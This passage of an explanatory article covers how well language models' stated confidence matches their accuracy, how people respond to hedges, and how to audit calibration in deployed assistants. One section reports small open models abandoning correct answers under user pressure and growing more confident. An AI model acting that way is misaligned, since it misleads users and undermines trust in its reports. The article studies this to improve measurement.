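| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers' confidence was also worse calibrated than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions that spread the models' confidence across the scale, which probably gave the models a larger advantage than typical questions would. All three models are also old. But the results show that an ordinary explanation can fail to convey information in the token probabilities about whether an answer is right.

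The second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or a close variant. Some gave long reasons, some gave short ones, and some gave only the answer and this opening phrase. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words, respectively.

People were more confident in an answer when the hedge expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when there was none. But long explanations raised their confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and didn't help them tell the two apart. Mean AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the hedge alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

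As in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the hedges didn't depend on whether the answer was likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose hedges did, by keeping only the ratings for which the hedge matched the model's token confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In these ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The result supports displays based on a useful confidence score, although nobody in the study used such a system.

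### Hedges on the right answers and on the wrong ones

People are usually less likely to accept an answer that contains a hedge. Whether that is useful depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people accept 80% of the unhedged answers and 40% of the hedged ones.

| Which answers have a hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
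|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| The 20 wrong ones | 64 | 8 | 89% |
| 20 chosen at random | 57.6 | 14.4 | 80% |

When hedges are placed at random, people accept fewer answers, but the ones they accept are no more accurate. On average, they avoid fewer than two wrong answers and miss more than six right ones.

Poelitz and colleagues tested this difference with 210 people. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI system chooses one that the person can't see. Participants viewed recorded exchanges and decided how they would respond. When they saw the system's original message, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and did no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

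Another group saw a message that also described the chosen piece precisely and included a hedge whenever the choice was wrong. This group accepted 36% of wrong choices and 74% of right ones. The descriptions account for some of the improvement. More importantly, the researchers knew which choices were wrong when they added the hedges, so this result shows what hedging could achieve if it were targeted almost perfectly.

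Another group saw hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty, which detected errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. People still responded to the hedges, but their decisions didn't improve. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

Models also seldom expressed uncertainty without being told to. On the same task, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. The error rate rose from 0% to 77% as instructions went from very detailed to vague.

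Highlights can have the same drawback as hedges. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

### Whether people make better decisions

Even a reliable warning that an answer is doubtful may not help someone who has no better one. In the multiple-choice part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to answer the questions themselves after reading the model's answer. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants recognise which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it didn't improve their own answers.

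Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues. People who saw the system's confidence were more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for them. A display may be more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, searching online was among the most common ways of checking.

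People may also pay little attention to confidence when they have other evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. For each bonus question, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations. The teams' accuracy rose from 43% before they saw the AI answers to 82% afterwards.

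The confidence scores seem to have contributed little to this improvement. One researcher, working from video recordings, noted that teams cited confidence as a reason for 2.2% of their decisions, agreement between the AI systems for 55% and their own knowledge for 35%. Following the confidence scores led to the right answer only 52% of the time. The teams may have been right to ignore the scores, which came from 16 differently built systems with no common calibration. But the study didn't vary the display, so we don't know what the teams would have done with better scores or none.

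An explanation's influence on the teams didn't always match its value. Quotations and wording similar to the question helped predict which explanations people would choose. Signs that the system had understood the question and reasoned coherently better predicted whether its answer was right. Evidence from the question itself helped predict both.

Biswas and Lin found that in everyday conversations, users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after an answer with uncertain wording. The ratio of users who asked to users who simply carried on was about 10% higher after such answers. They adjusted for topic, answer length and model, but the comparison doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference. They also couldn't tell from the records whether users opened a link or looked something up elsewhere.

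Some interviewees in Warren and colleagues' study said they would use a model's confidence to decide how much of their own research to do. That could save them time if most of the model's mistakes came with low confidence, but not if the model nearly always reports certainty, as the small ones Cacioli tested do.

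## How can calibration be measured in a deployed assistant?

A company can measure its assistant's calibration by checking a random sample of the answers the assistant has given to real users. This takes more work than running a benchmark because real conversations have no answer key and often no confidence score. But it tests the product people use, which is built around one or more models, while a benchmark tests a model on its own.

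### Why a benchmark score may not carry over

A deployed assistant receives text that the benchmark didn't include, such as hidden instructions, saved memories and search results. Even irrelevant text can change reported confidence. When Zhang and colleagues put short, irrelevant remarks such as "Square circles can run faster than triangles" before questions to three small open models, mean confidence rose from 84.3% to 86.5%. Search results can also change accuracy, because the model can take an answer from them instead of relying on its training, and its confidence may not change by the same amount.

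Some products also switch between models. Suppose a large model answers 70% of questions and a small one answers the rest. Both report 90% confidence every time, but the large model is right 90% of the time and the small one 70%. Overall, the answers users see are right 84% of the time. If the company later sends half of all questions to the small model, that figure falls to 80%, although neither model has changed.

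Users' questions also differ from benchmark questions, most of which have one short correct answer. Users ask for explanations, plans and advice, which may contain many claims or none that can be checked. In about a quarter of the exchanges that Biswas and Lin analysed, the assistant made no checkable claim or the user's reply didn't address one.

Finally, asking a model for a confidence number could change its answer, so the auditor would be testing answers that users would never have received. The available evidence suggests this is a small problem for short answers. *Darmok* (2026) reports a test of two models on 463 cryptic crossword clues, in which accuracy barely differed with and without a request for confidence. Zhang and colleagues also found no change in accuracy on eight classification tasks. In their study, the request slightly lowered the token confidence of base models but had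 no measurable effect on that of post-trained models. Neither test covered long answers.

### An audit, step by step

1. Draw answers at random from the log of real conversations, including answers that nobody complained about. For each one, record the topic, the date, the model version, the position in the conversation and whether the assistant used search.
2. Split each answer into claims that someone can check separately. Set aside opinions, jokes and other text that can't be right or wrong, and count how much there is.
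3. Record the confidence that the user saw. If the assistant didn't show any, ask the model for a number afterwards or estimate one from its wording.
4. Have people who know the subject judge whether each claim was correct on the date of the answer, without seeing the confidence. Remove percentages and hedges from the text first, because confident wording might influence the checkers as it influences other readers.
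5. Calculate the overconfidence gap, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, with a margin of error for each.
6. Repeat the audit for each major topic and after every change of model.

If the auditor has to ask for a number in step 3, doing so in a separate request after the model has answered leaves the original answer unchanged. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used this order, asking for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explaining what 0, 70 and 100 meant. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) asked for the judgement and the confidence in one reply, but put the confidence last so that the model committed to its judgement first.

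The wording of the request can affect the confidence a model reports. To check for this, the auditor can also keep each answer fixed and ask for confidence again in two other wordings with the same meaning, as in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). If the numbers differ widely, the audit is partly measuring the wording. Even if they agree, they describe the model rather than what users saw, because the auditor asked for them afterwards.

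Usually only the company that runs the assistant can draw a random sample of its conversations. Outside researchers depend on those that people have chosen to share or donate, which may not be typical.

### How many answers to check

Suppose an assistant has given 1,000 answers, 800 with a reported confidence of 95% and 200 with 60%. Checking them all would take too much work, so an auditor checks 50 from each group.

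| Confidence | Answers | Checked | Right | Accuracy | Answers represented by each check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 16 |
| 60% | 200 | 50 | 24 | 48% | 4 |

The auditor checked one in 16 of the first group and one in four of the second. To estimate accuracy for all 1,000 answers, each checked answer has to count for the number it represents:

(45 × 16 + 24 × 4) / 1,000 = 816 / 1,000 = 81.6%

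Mean confidence is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, so the overconfidence gap is 6.4 points. If the auditor forgot the weights, they would calculate accuracy as 69 out of 100, and the gap from the true mean confidence would be 19 points, about three times too large.

Checking equal numbers of answers from each confidence group is still worthwhile, because a simple random sample of 100 answers would contain only about 20 at 60% confidence, too few to estimate that group's accuracy precisely.

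An accuracy estimate from a small sample has a wide margin of error. For a simple random sample of n answers with accuracy a, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 100 checked answers and 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for accuracy is 1.96 × 0.03, or about 6 percentage points either way. Halving the margin to 3 points takes about 400 answers.

In the example with two groups, the margin for the weighted accuracy is

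1.96 × √(0.8² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 50 + 0.2² × 0.48 × 0.52 / 50) = 0.072

The overconfidence gap is therefore 6.4 points, give or take 7.2. With only 100 checked answers, the assistant could be overconfident by nearly 14 points or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of error on real benchmark data. They repeatedly drew samples of 200 questions from larger sets and recalculated accuracy, ECE and several other measures. The typical estimate differed from the value for the larger set by about 2.5 points, but about one in twenty differed by more than 10.

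The margins matter even more when the auditor compares two audits. If each has a margin of 7.2 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 10, so the auditor could detect only a large change after an update. Updates can move calibration in either direction. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the ECE of reported confidence fell from 26 to 20 points between the first two versions of Mistral 7B. It rose from 20 to 23 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, though this could be chance. The auditor can compare the old and new models more precisely by asking both the same questions, because differences between questions then no longer add to the error. The auditor still needs a fresh sample of real conversations, since users may ask different things after an update.

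### How to convert hedges into numbers

Most answers contain words such as "probably" instead of a percentage. The simplest way to convert these words to numbers is to give the model a fixed list of phrases with stated meanings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed models their earlier answers and ten phrases to choose from. For example, "Likely" meant 60% to 70% and "Almost certain" meant 90% to 100%. An auditor could record the midpoints, 65% and 95%. But this only works if the model has seen the list, because "likely" has no agreed value in ordinary conversation.

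The alternative is to estimate how confident an answer sounds to a reader. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that uses three small language models as raters. Each rater scores the answer three times, from 0 to 100, on how confident the wording is, ignoring whether the answer is true. The mean of the nine scores is the answer's confidence.

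The method also records how far the scores agree, using a quantity called concentration:

concentration = m(1 − m) / v − 1

where m is the mean score on a scale from 0 to 1 and v is the variance of the scores. Suppose two hedges both have a mean of 0.7. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, their concentrations are 20 and 4.25. Both count as 70% confidence, but readers are more likely to disagree about what the second one means.

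Yeh and colleagues also built a dictionary of hedges. They had a model insert each hedge into up to 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The movie is good", so that the raters could judge only the wording. With three raters and three readings, each hedge received up to 180 scores.

To test the model raters, Yeh and colleagues compared the models' scores with human scores for a set of statements. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the models and the people ranked the statements identically. This doesn't show that the scores themselves match, because the models could score every statement 10 points too high without changing the order. The raters' instructions also included examples of human scores from the same source as the test, which probably made agreement easier.

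Answers without any hedge are a bigger problem for an audit. Yeh and colleagues told the raters to score these close to 100, so an assistant that never hedges will look overconfident unless it is nearly always right. If 88% of an assistant's unhedged answers are correct, they look 12 points overconfident when the auditor counts them as 100% confidence, but only 2 points when the auditor uses 90%. It is safer to report the accuracy of unhedged answers separately and show how the gap changes with the assumed value. Abstentions also need a separate count, because the raters were told to give a high score to a firm statement that there isn't enough information to answer.

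### Long answers

A single confidence score is hard to interpret when an answer contains several claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and died in Vienna" contains four, and the last is wrong because she died in France. If the assistant reports 75% confidence, that matches the share of correct claims, but the answer as a whole is wrong. If each of four claims independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

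Auditors can avoid this problem by calculating the usual scores over individual claims instead of whole answers. Each claim gets its own confidence and its own right-or-wrong label, as in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026).

In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) tested this approach on six models. They used a small version of GPT-4o to split each answer into claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns so that each claim made sense alone. They calculated confidence in each claim from the share of repeated answers that contained it, a check of the claim itself, or a weighted average of the two.

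For GPT-4o, claim-level ECE was 0.6 points on trivia questions but 41.2 points on questions about common misconceptions. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the second figure to the model fluently repeating false beliefs, which makes its confidence in them high. However, the published settings show that the trivia score used only agreement between repeated answers, while the misconceptions score used only the check of each claim, so the difference may come partly from how confidence was estimated.

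On trivia, the claim scores had excellent ECE but were worse at separating right from wrong than the simplest method in the study, which scored whole answers (AUROC 0.62 versus 0.77). Both question sets require short answers, so the study provides little evidence about essays or reports. For models that reason at length, the study recommends extracting claims only from the final answer, so that the audit doesn't fill up with intermediate steps the model may have later rejected.

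Splitting answers into claims produces more data, but not as much more as it seems. If an assistant misunderstands a question, several of its claims are likely to be wrong together. When every answer has m claims and the correlation between claims in the same answer is r, the margin of error is about as wide as if the number of independent claims were

total claims / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 50 answers contain ten claims each, and claims within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 claims provide about as much information as 179 independent ones. Resampling whole conversations instead of single claims is a simple way to get a margin of error that accounts for this correlation.

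Measuring calibration separately for several topics takes many answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) used 300 long answers for each of eight topics, such as biographies and cities, and recommends several hundred per topic for reliable estimates. That study had to divide its data into three parts, so an audit that only measures calibration might need fewer.

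### Conversations with several turns

An assistant can be well calibrated in its first answer and badly calibrated after the user objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested this on three small open models. Each model answered a question and then received a message meant to persuade it to change its answer. The researchers calculated ECE separately for each turn. The table shows the ECE of reported confidence, in points, for the first and second answers.

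| Model | Trivia | Science questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 → 42 | 15 → 32 | 42 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 → 58 | 20 → 35 | 34 → 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 → 31 | 15 → 20 | 48 → 47 |

ECE rose in eight of the nine cases. A closer look at Llama showed that it changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and that it often became more confident when it made this mistake. In 24% of the cases where its token confidence rose between the two answers, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

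A score for the whole conversation can hide worse calibration in later turns. Llama's ECE on trivia was 26 points over all turns but 42 points for the second turn. An audit should therefore report first answers and later answers separately, and separate out the later answers that follow an objection.

The test was harsher than everyday use, because every second message was an attempt to change the model's answer. In Biswas and Lin's records, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. Real users are also sometimes right, in which case the assistant should change its answer. Larger commercial models may resist pressure better than the three in this test.

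### Why disputed answers are a biased sample

A perfectly calibrated assistant can look overconfident if a company measures calibration only on answers that users have complained about or corrected. These answers are convenient because someone has already looked at them, but they are a biased sample when users dispute wrong answers more often than right ones. Exams built from questions that models had already failed have a similar problem. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, and 800 are right. If users dispute 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the disputed answers include 40 right and 60 wrong. Accuracy among them is 40%, so the assistant appears overconfident by 40 percentage points.

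Weighting can't correct this bias, because the auditor doesn't know how likely users were to dispute each answer. That likelihood depends on whether the answer was right, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. In the earlier sampling example, the auditor also checked a larger share of the doubtful answers, but chose that share in advance and so could correct for it. If the auditor had checked only the answers at 60% confidence, they would have measured 48% accuracy and learned nothing about the other 800 answers.

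Disputes are also concentrated in certain conversations and topics. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers. In the most sceptical tenth of these conversations, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of those answers. About 14% of technical-help conversations were in this group, compared with 5% of writing conversations, so a sample of disputed answers would overrepresent technical help.

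Complaints are still useful for finding specific errors to fix, but to measure calibration, the auditor needs answers chosen without regard to what users said about them.

### Errors made by an AI judge

Having experts check hundreds of claims is expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes then become part of the calibration score. Let s be the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and t the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

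a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

Suppose a judge with s = 95% and t = 80% marks the answers in the sampling example.

| Confidence | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge | True gap | Gap according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 87.5% | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| 60% | 48% | 56% | 12 points | 4 points |
| All answers | 81.6% | 81.2% | 6.4 points | 6.8 points |

The overall result is almost correct because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But the mistakes hide most of the overconfidence in the 60% group and exaggerate it in the 95% group. An auditor who compared only overall accuracy with a human check would miss these distortions.

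If people check some of the judge's verdicts, the auditor can estimate s and t and correct the measured accuracy m:

a = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the 60% group, this gives (0.56 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.48, the true accuracy. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in every group. That may be false if confident wording influences the judge, or if the judge makes the same factual errors as the assistant. Yeh and colleagues told their AI grader to ignore hedges, but removing hedges from the text before grading is safer.

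People need to check the verdicts for both false positives and false negatives. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label users' replies, and one person reviewed a sample of the labels. The reviewer agreed with 89% of 200 labels for requests for support and 92% of 200 labels for disputes. But nobody reviewed the other replies, so the number of requests and disputes that the model missed is unknown.

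Simple grading software can cause errors of a similar size. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* used a program to compare answers to 100 trivia questions with lists of accepted answers, which put accuracy at 86% for DeepSeek Flash and 88% for Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy rose to 90.9% and 91.9% after a manual review found seven right answers that the program had marked wrong and one disputed question was removed. This would lower the overconfidence gap by about 4 or 5 points if confidence stayed the same.

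### Withholding information the model needs

A random sample may contain few questions that the assistant should decline to answer, so an audit can add some. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues did this in *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026) with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They gave five models the original questions, then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which now counted as the right choice.

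| Model | Accuracy, original | Mean confidence, original | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence, correct option removed | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% | 76% |

The last column is the share of all questions that a model got wrong while reporting more than 80% confidence. The table leaves out Llama 3 8B because its published figures are inconsistent, with a higher share of confident wrong answers (82.8%) than of wrong answers overall (79.8%). That model chose the new option only 16% of the time.

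GPT-5's results show that a benchmark score may be a poor guide to such cases. The model was underconfident by 2 points on the original questions but overconfident by 50 when the correct option was removed. It did lower its confidence by about 12 points after the change, and it made the fewest confident errors, even though it chose the new option less often than GPT-4o did.

The study provides less clear evidence about how models handle missing clinical information, because the researchers removed an answer option rather than facts about the patient. A doctor who knew the correct treatment might reasonably object that it wasn't on the list rather than say there was too little information. The test therefore mainly shows whether a model will reject a list of wrong options.

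Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that details might be missing, without removing any details. GPT-5's confidence hardly changed, which they count as a failure. But its accuracy hardly changed either, so becoming much less confident would have made it worse calibrated.

An auditor could get closer to real use by removing a fact from the question itself. For example, one version of a question about a drug's dose might include the patient's kidney function, and the other might leave it out. If doctors confirm that the dose depends on kidney function, the assistant should respond to the second version by asking for it or reporting much lower confidence. Comparing the assistant's responses to the two versions of each question shows whether it does.

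## When models disagree, should the more confident one be believed?

Higher confidence alone is not enough reason to believe one model over another, because the more confident model may report high confidence for nearly everything. A reader also needs to know how often each model has been right at the confidence level it reports.

### Usual confidence and confidence on this question

A model's reported confidence in an answer reflects both its average confidence and how far it is above or below that average on this question. Suppose model X averages 96% and reports 92%, while model Y averages 70% and reports 85%. X is more confident, but it is 4 points below its average, while Y is 15 points above its own. If both models' confidence rises and falls with their accuracy, this question is probably harder than usual for X and easier than usual for Y.

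*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) shows how much models can differ in the confidence they usually report. Five models with web access judged 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a commercial fact-checking company whose CEO is the paper's first author. Each model chose one of five verdicts, from "True" to "False", and reported its confidence from 1 to 10. On the 997 claims for which all five gave a usable verdict, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 10 on 69% and Claude Fable 5 on 18%. A 9 is therefore low for Gemini but fairly high for Claude, which reported 8 or less about half the time.

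Two oddities affect these figures. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid output for some claims, so 142 of its 997 answers came from Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini reported a confidence of 1 on 24 claims, always with a plain "True" or "False", and never reported anything from 2 to 7. The 1s may stand for complete certainty on a scale from 0 to 1.

The five models also agreed less about confidence than about the claims. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77 for verdicts and 0.44 for confidence. Part of that difference may come from the narrow range of the confidence scores, 76% of which were 9 or 10.

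### Six models and three exam answers

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) reports a case in which the most confident model was the least accurate. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand for a college biology course. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Lee gave six models all three texts and asked them to match each one to an age and gender, giving a confidence from 0 to 100.

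The study included 1,081 sessions with several versions of the instructions. The table gives accuracy and confidence for the version with no information about where the texts came from. The correlations combine data from four versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 points | 0.12 |
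| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 points | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 1 point | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 38 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 60 points | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 65 points | 0.02 |

Someone who trusted the most confident model would have followed DeepSeek V4, which did no better than random matching, which would get a third of the labels right. Claude Fable 5 was right far more often but reported confidence 21 points lower.

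Comparing a model's reported confidence on each answer with its own average wouldn't have helped much either. Only Claude tended to be more confident when it was right, and the relationship was weak. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's and DeepSeek's confidence had no measurable relationship with whether they were right, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was within a point of its accuracy.

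These results come from three texts that Lee selected because their style suggests the wrong age. Each session used the same three texts and labels, so the study repeats one puzzle with six possible answers. Claude's 94% means it solved this puzzle in 33 of 36 sessions. A negative correlation may mean only that a model was surest about a text it usually mislabeled.

The study therefore shows that a model can report 88% confidence while doing no better than guessing, and that another can report 67% while nearly always being right. It can't show how often this happens, or which of the six models is best calibrated on ordinary questions. Lee makes the same point and presents the work as a case study. The signed originals are also missing, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them.

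### Recalibrating each model separately

Recalibration makes two models' reported confidence comparable by replacing each figure with that model's past accuracy at that confidence level. Suppose two models disagree, the first reporting 95% confidence and the second 80%. If the first has been right 75% of the time when it reported 95%, and the second has been right 85% of the time when it reported 80%, the second model's answer is more credible, even though its reported confidence is 15 points lower.

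It doesn't deserve 85% belief, however, because the models disagree and can't both be right. If their errors are independent, the possible cases are:

- only the second model is right: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- only the first model is right: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- both are wrong, with different answers: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

These add up to 0.3625, and dividing each by that total gives a 59% chance that the second model is right, a 31% chance that the first is, and a 10% chance that neither is. This calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is usually untrue of real models, so the same two models' record on earlier questions where they disagreed would be better evidence.

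A reliable comparison takes a few hundred checked answers. With 100 answers from each model at the relevant confidence level, the 10-point difference between 75% and 85% accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points. With about 250 from each, a tester would detect a difference of that size four times out of five. The tester can draw these answers directly from the relevant confidence level.

A model's past accuracy may not predict its accuracy on a new topic. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier set of maths problems, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A correction based on Math500 would have left the model badly overconfident on MinervaMath.

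An update can have a similar effect. In Lee's test, GPT-4o was overconfident by 60 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which the same company released about two years later, was overconfident by 1 point. Subtracting the same 60 points from the newer model's mean confidence would have lowered it to 4%, although the model was right 63% of the time. Most updates probably change overconfidence less than this, but the tester has to check new answers to find out.

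Even the same model may need a new correction if the prompt or settings change. When Lee introduced the texts as answers from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that in one open model, higher token confidence went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

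### Confidence-weighted voting within one model

When a tester samples several answers to the same question from one model, confidence can help in choosing between them. Plain majority voting takes the most common answer, while confidence-weighted voting counts each answer in proportion to its confidence. If nine answers are "yes", each with a confidence of 5 out of 10, and seven are "no", each with 8 out of 10, "yes" wins the plain vote by 9 to 7, but "no" wins the weighted vote by 56 to 45.

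In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested weighting votes by confidence with GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks, using 16 samples per question. Plain voting got 73.1% right. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when the model chose between three confidence levels, which counted as one, two or three votes, and to 78.3% when it gave a score from 0 to 10. The plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt may explain some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as an illustration and recommend checking the method on separate answers before using it.

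Other tests found smaller gains or none. On trivia questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports 78.6% accuracy for plain voting over 16 samples from one model and 79.1% for weighted voting. Taking the single most confident answer was less accurate than either, at 77.8%.

Althoubi compared weighted voting with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, model and question set. After correction for the number of comparisons, weighting gave no reliable improvement in any of them. The two kinds of vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting had little chance to help. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, answer length and hedging words rather than reported percentages, so this result doesn't directly contradict the gains Zhang and colleagues found.

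Weighting by token confidence may be especially weak when a model searches the web. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on four sets of search tasks. Compared with plain voting, weighting by token confidence raised accuracy by more than 1 point in five of the 20 combinations, and left it unchanged or lowered it in eight. Kook and colleagues explain that a model assigns high probability to words it copies from a page it has just read, whether or not the page answers the question, so right and wrong answers get similar confidence.

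### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

A system can also use confidence to decide which cases need a more expensive model. In April 2026, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* tested this at the education non-profit Khan Academy, with 2,100 decisions about whether a student had shown understanding of a point in mathematics. A small model made each decision and reported its confidence. If its confidence was below a threshold, the decision of a larger model from the same company replaced the small model's.

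The table measures agreement with human experts by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Small and large model | AUROC of small model's confidence | Threshold | Cases passed on | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, combined | Kappa, large alone | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 77% | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
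| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 80% | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 99% | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The Claude pair came close to the large model's result at about a quarter of the cost, partly because Haiku was already nearly as good as Opus. But Haiku's confidence also identified the difficult decisions. Its kappa was 0.21 on the cases it passed to Opus and 0.83 on the rest. The GPT pair also lost almost nothing against its large model, but the small model passed nearly half the cases to the large one. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all high, and its pair fell measurably short of the large model.

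The study chose each threshold on the same decisions it used to measure the results. Testing on held-out portions of the data gave almost the same kappa, but a company adopting the method would still need its own checked answers to set the threshold.

### Why success within one model doesn't make numbers comparable

Routing depends on the order of one model's confidence reports, not their absolute level. If a small model added 5 points to every report, the tester could raise the threshold by 5 points and forward the same cases. Similarly, doubling every score in a weighted vote among one model's samples wouldn't change the winner.

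Adding 5 points to one model's reported confidence can make it the more confident of two models, although neither has learned anything. In a vote across models weighted by confidence, doubling one model's scores doubles its weight.

Under the Khan Academy thresholds, a case would go to a larger model if Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported 95% confidence, but not if Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 80%. Each threshold works for its own model, but someone comparing the two numbers directly would trust the wrong model more. The larger models in that study didn't report confidence, and the voting experiments compared samples from one model, so none of these results tests whether the more confident of two models is more likely to be right.

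Low confidence from even one model can still be a useful warning. In the Lenz study, Jordanov and colleagues grouped claims by the lowest confidence reported among the five models. When every model reported 9 or 10, two models gave verdicts at least two categories apart on 3% of claims. When at least one model reported 6 or less, this happened on 54%. The study had no answer key, so it shows that low confidence goes with disagreement but can't show which model was right.

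### Agreement between models

When three or more models answer a question, a reader can count how many agree instead of comparing their confidence. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the three models always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no more often than any one of them.

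*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate, similar in size or from the same developer. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from Google and the company Writer did so on more than 99%, although no public information links them.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

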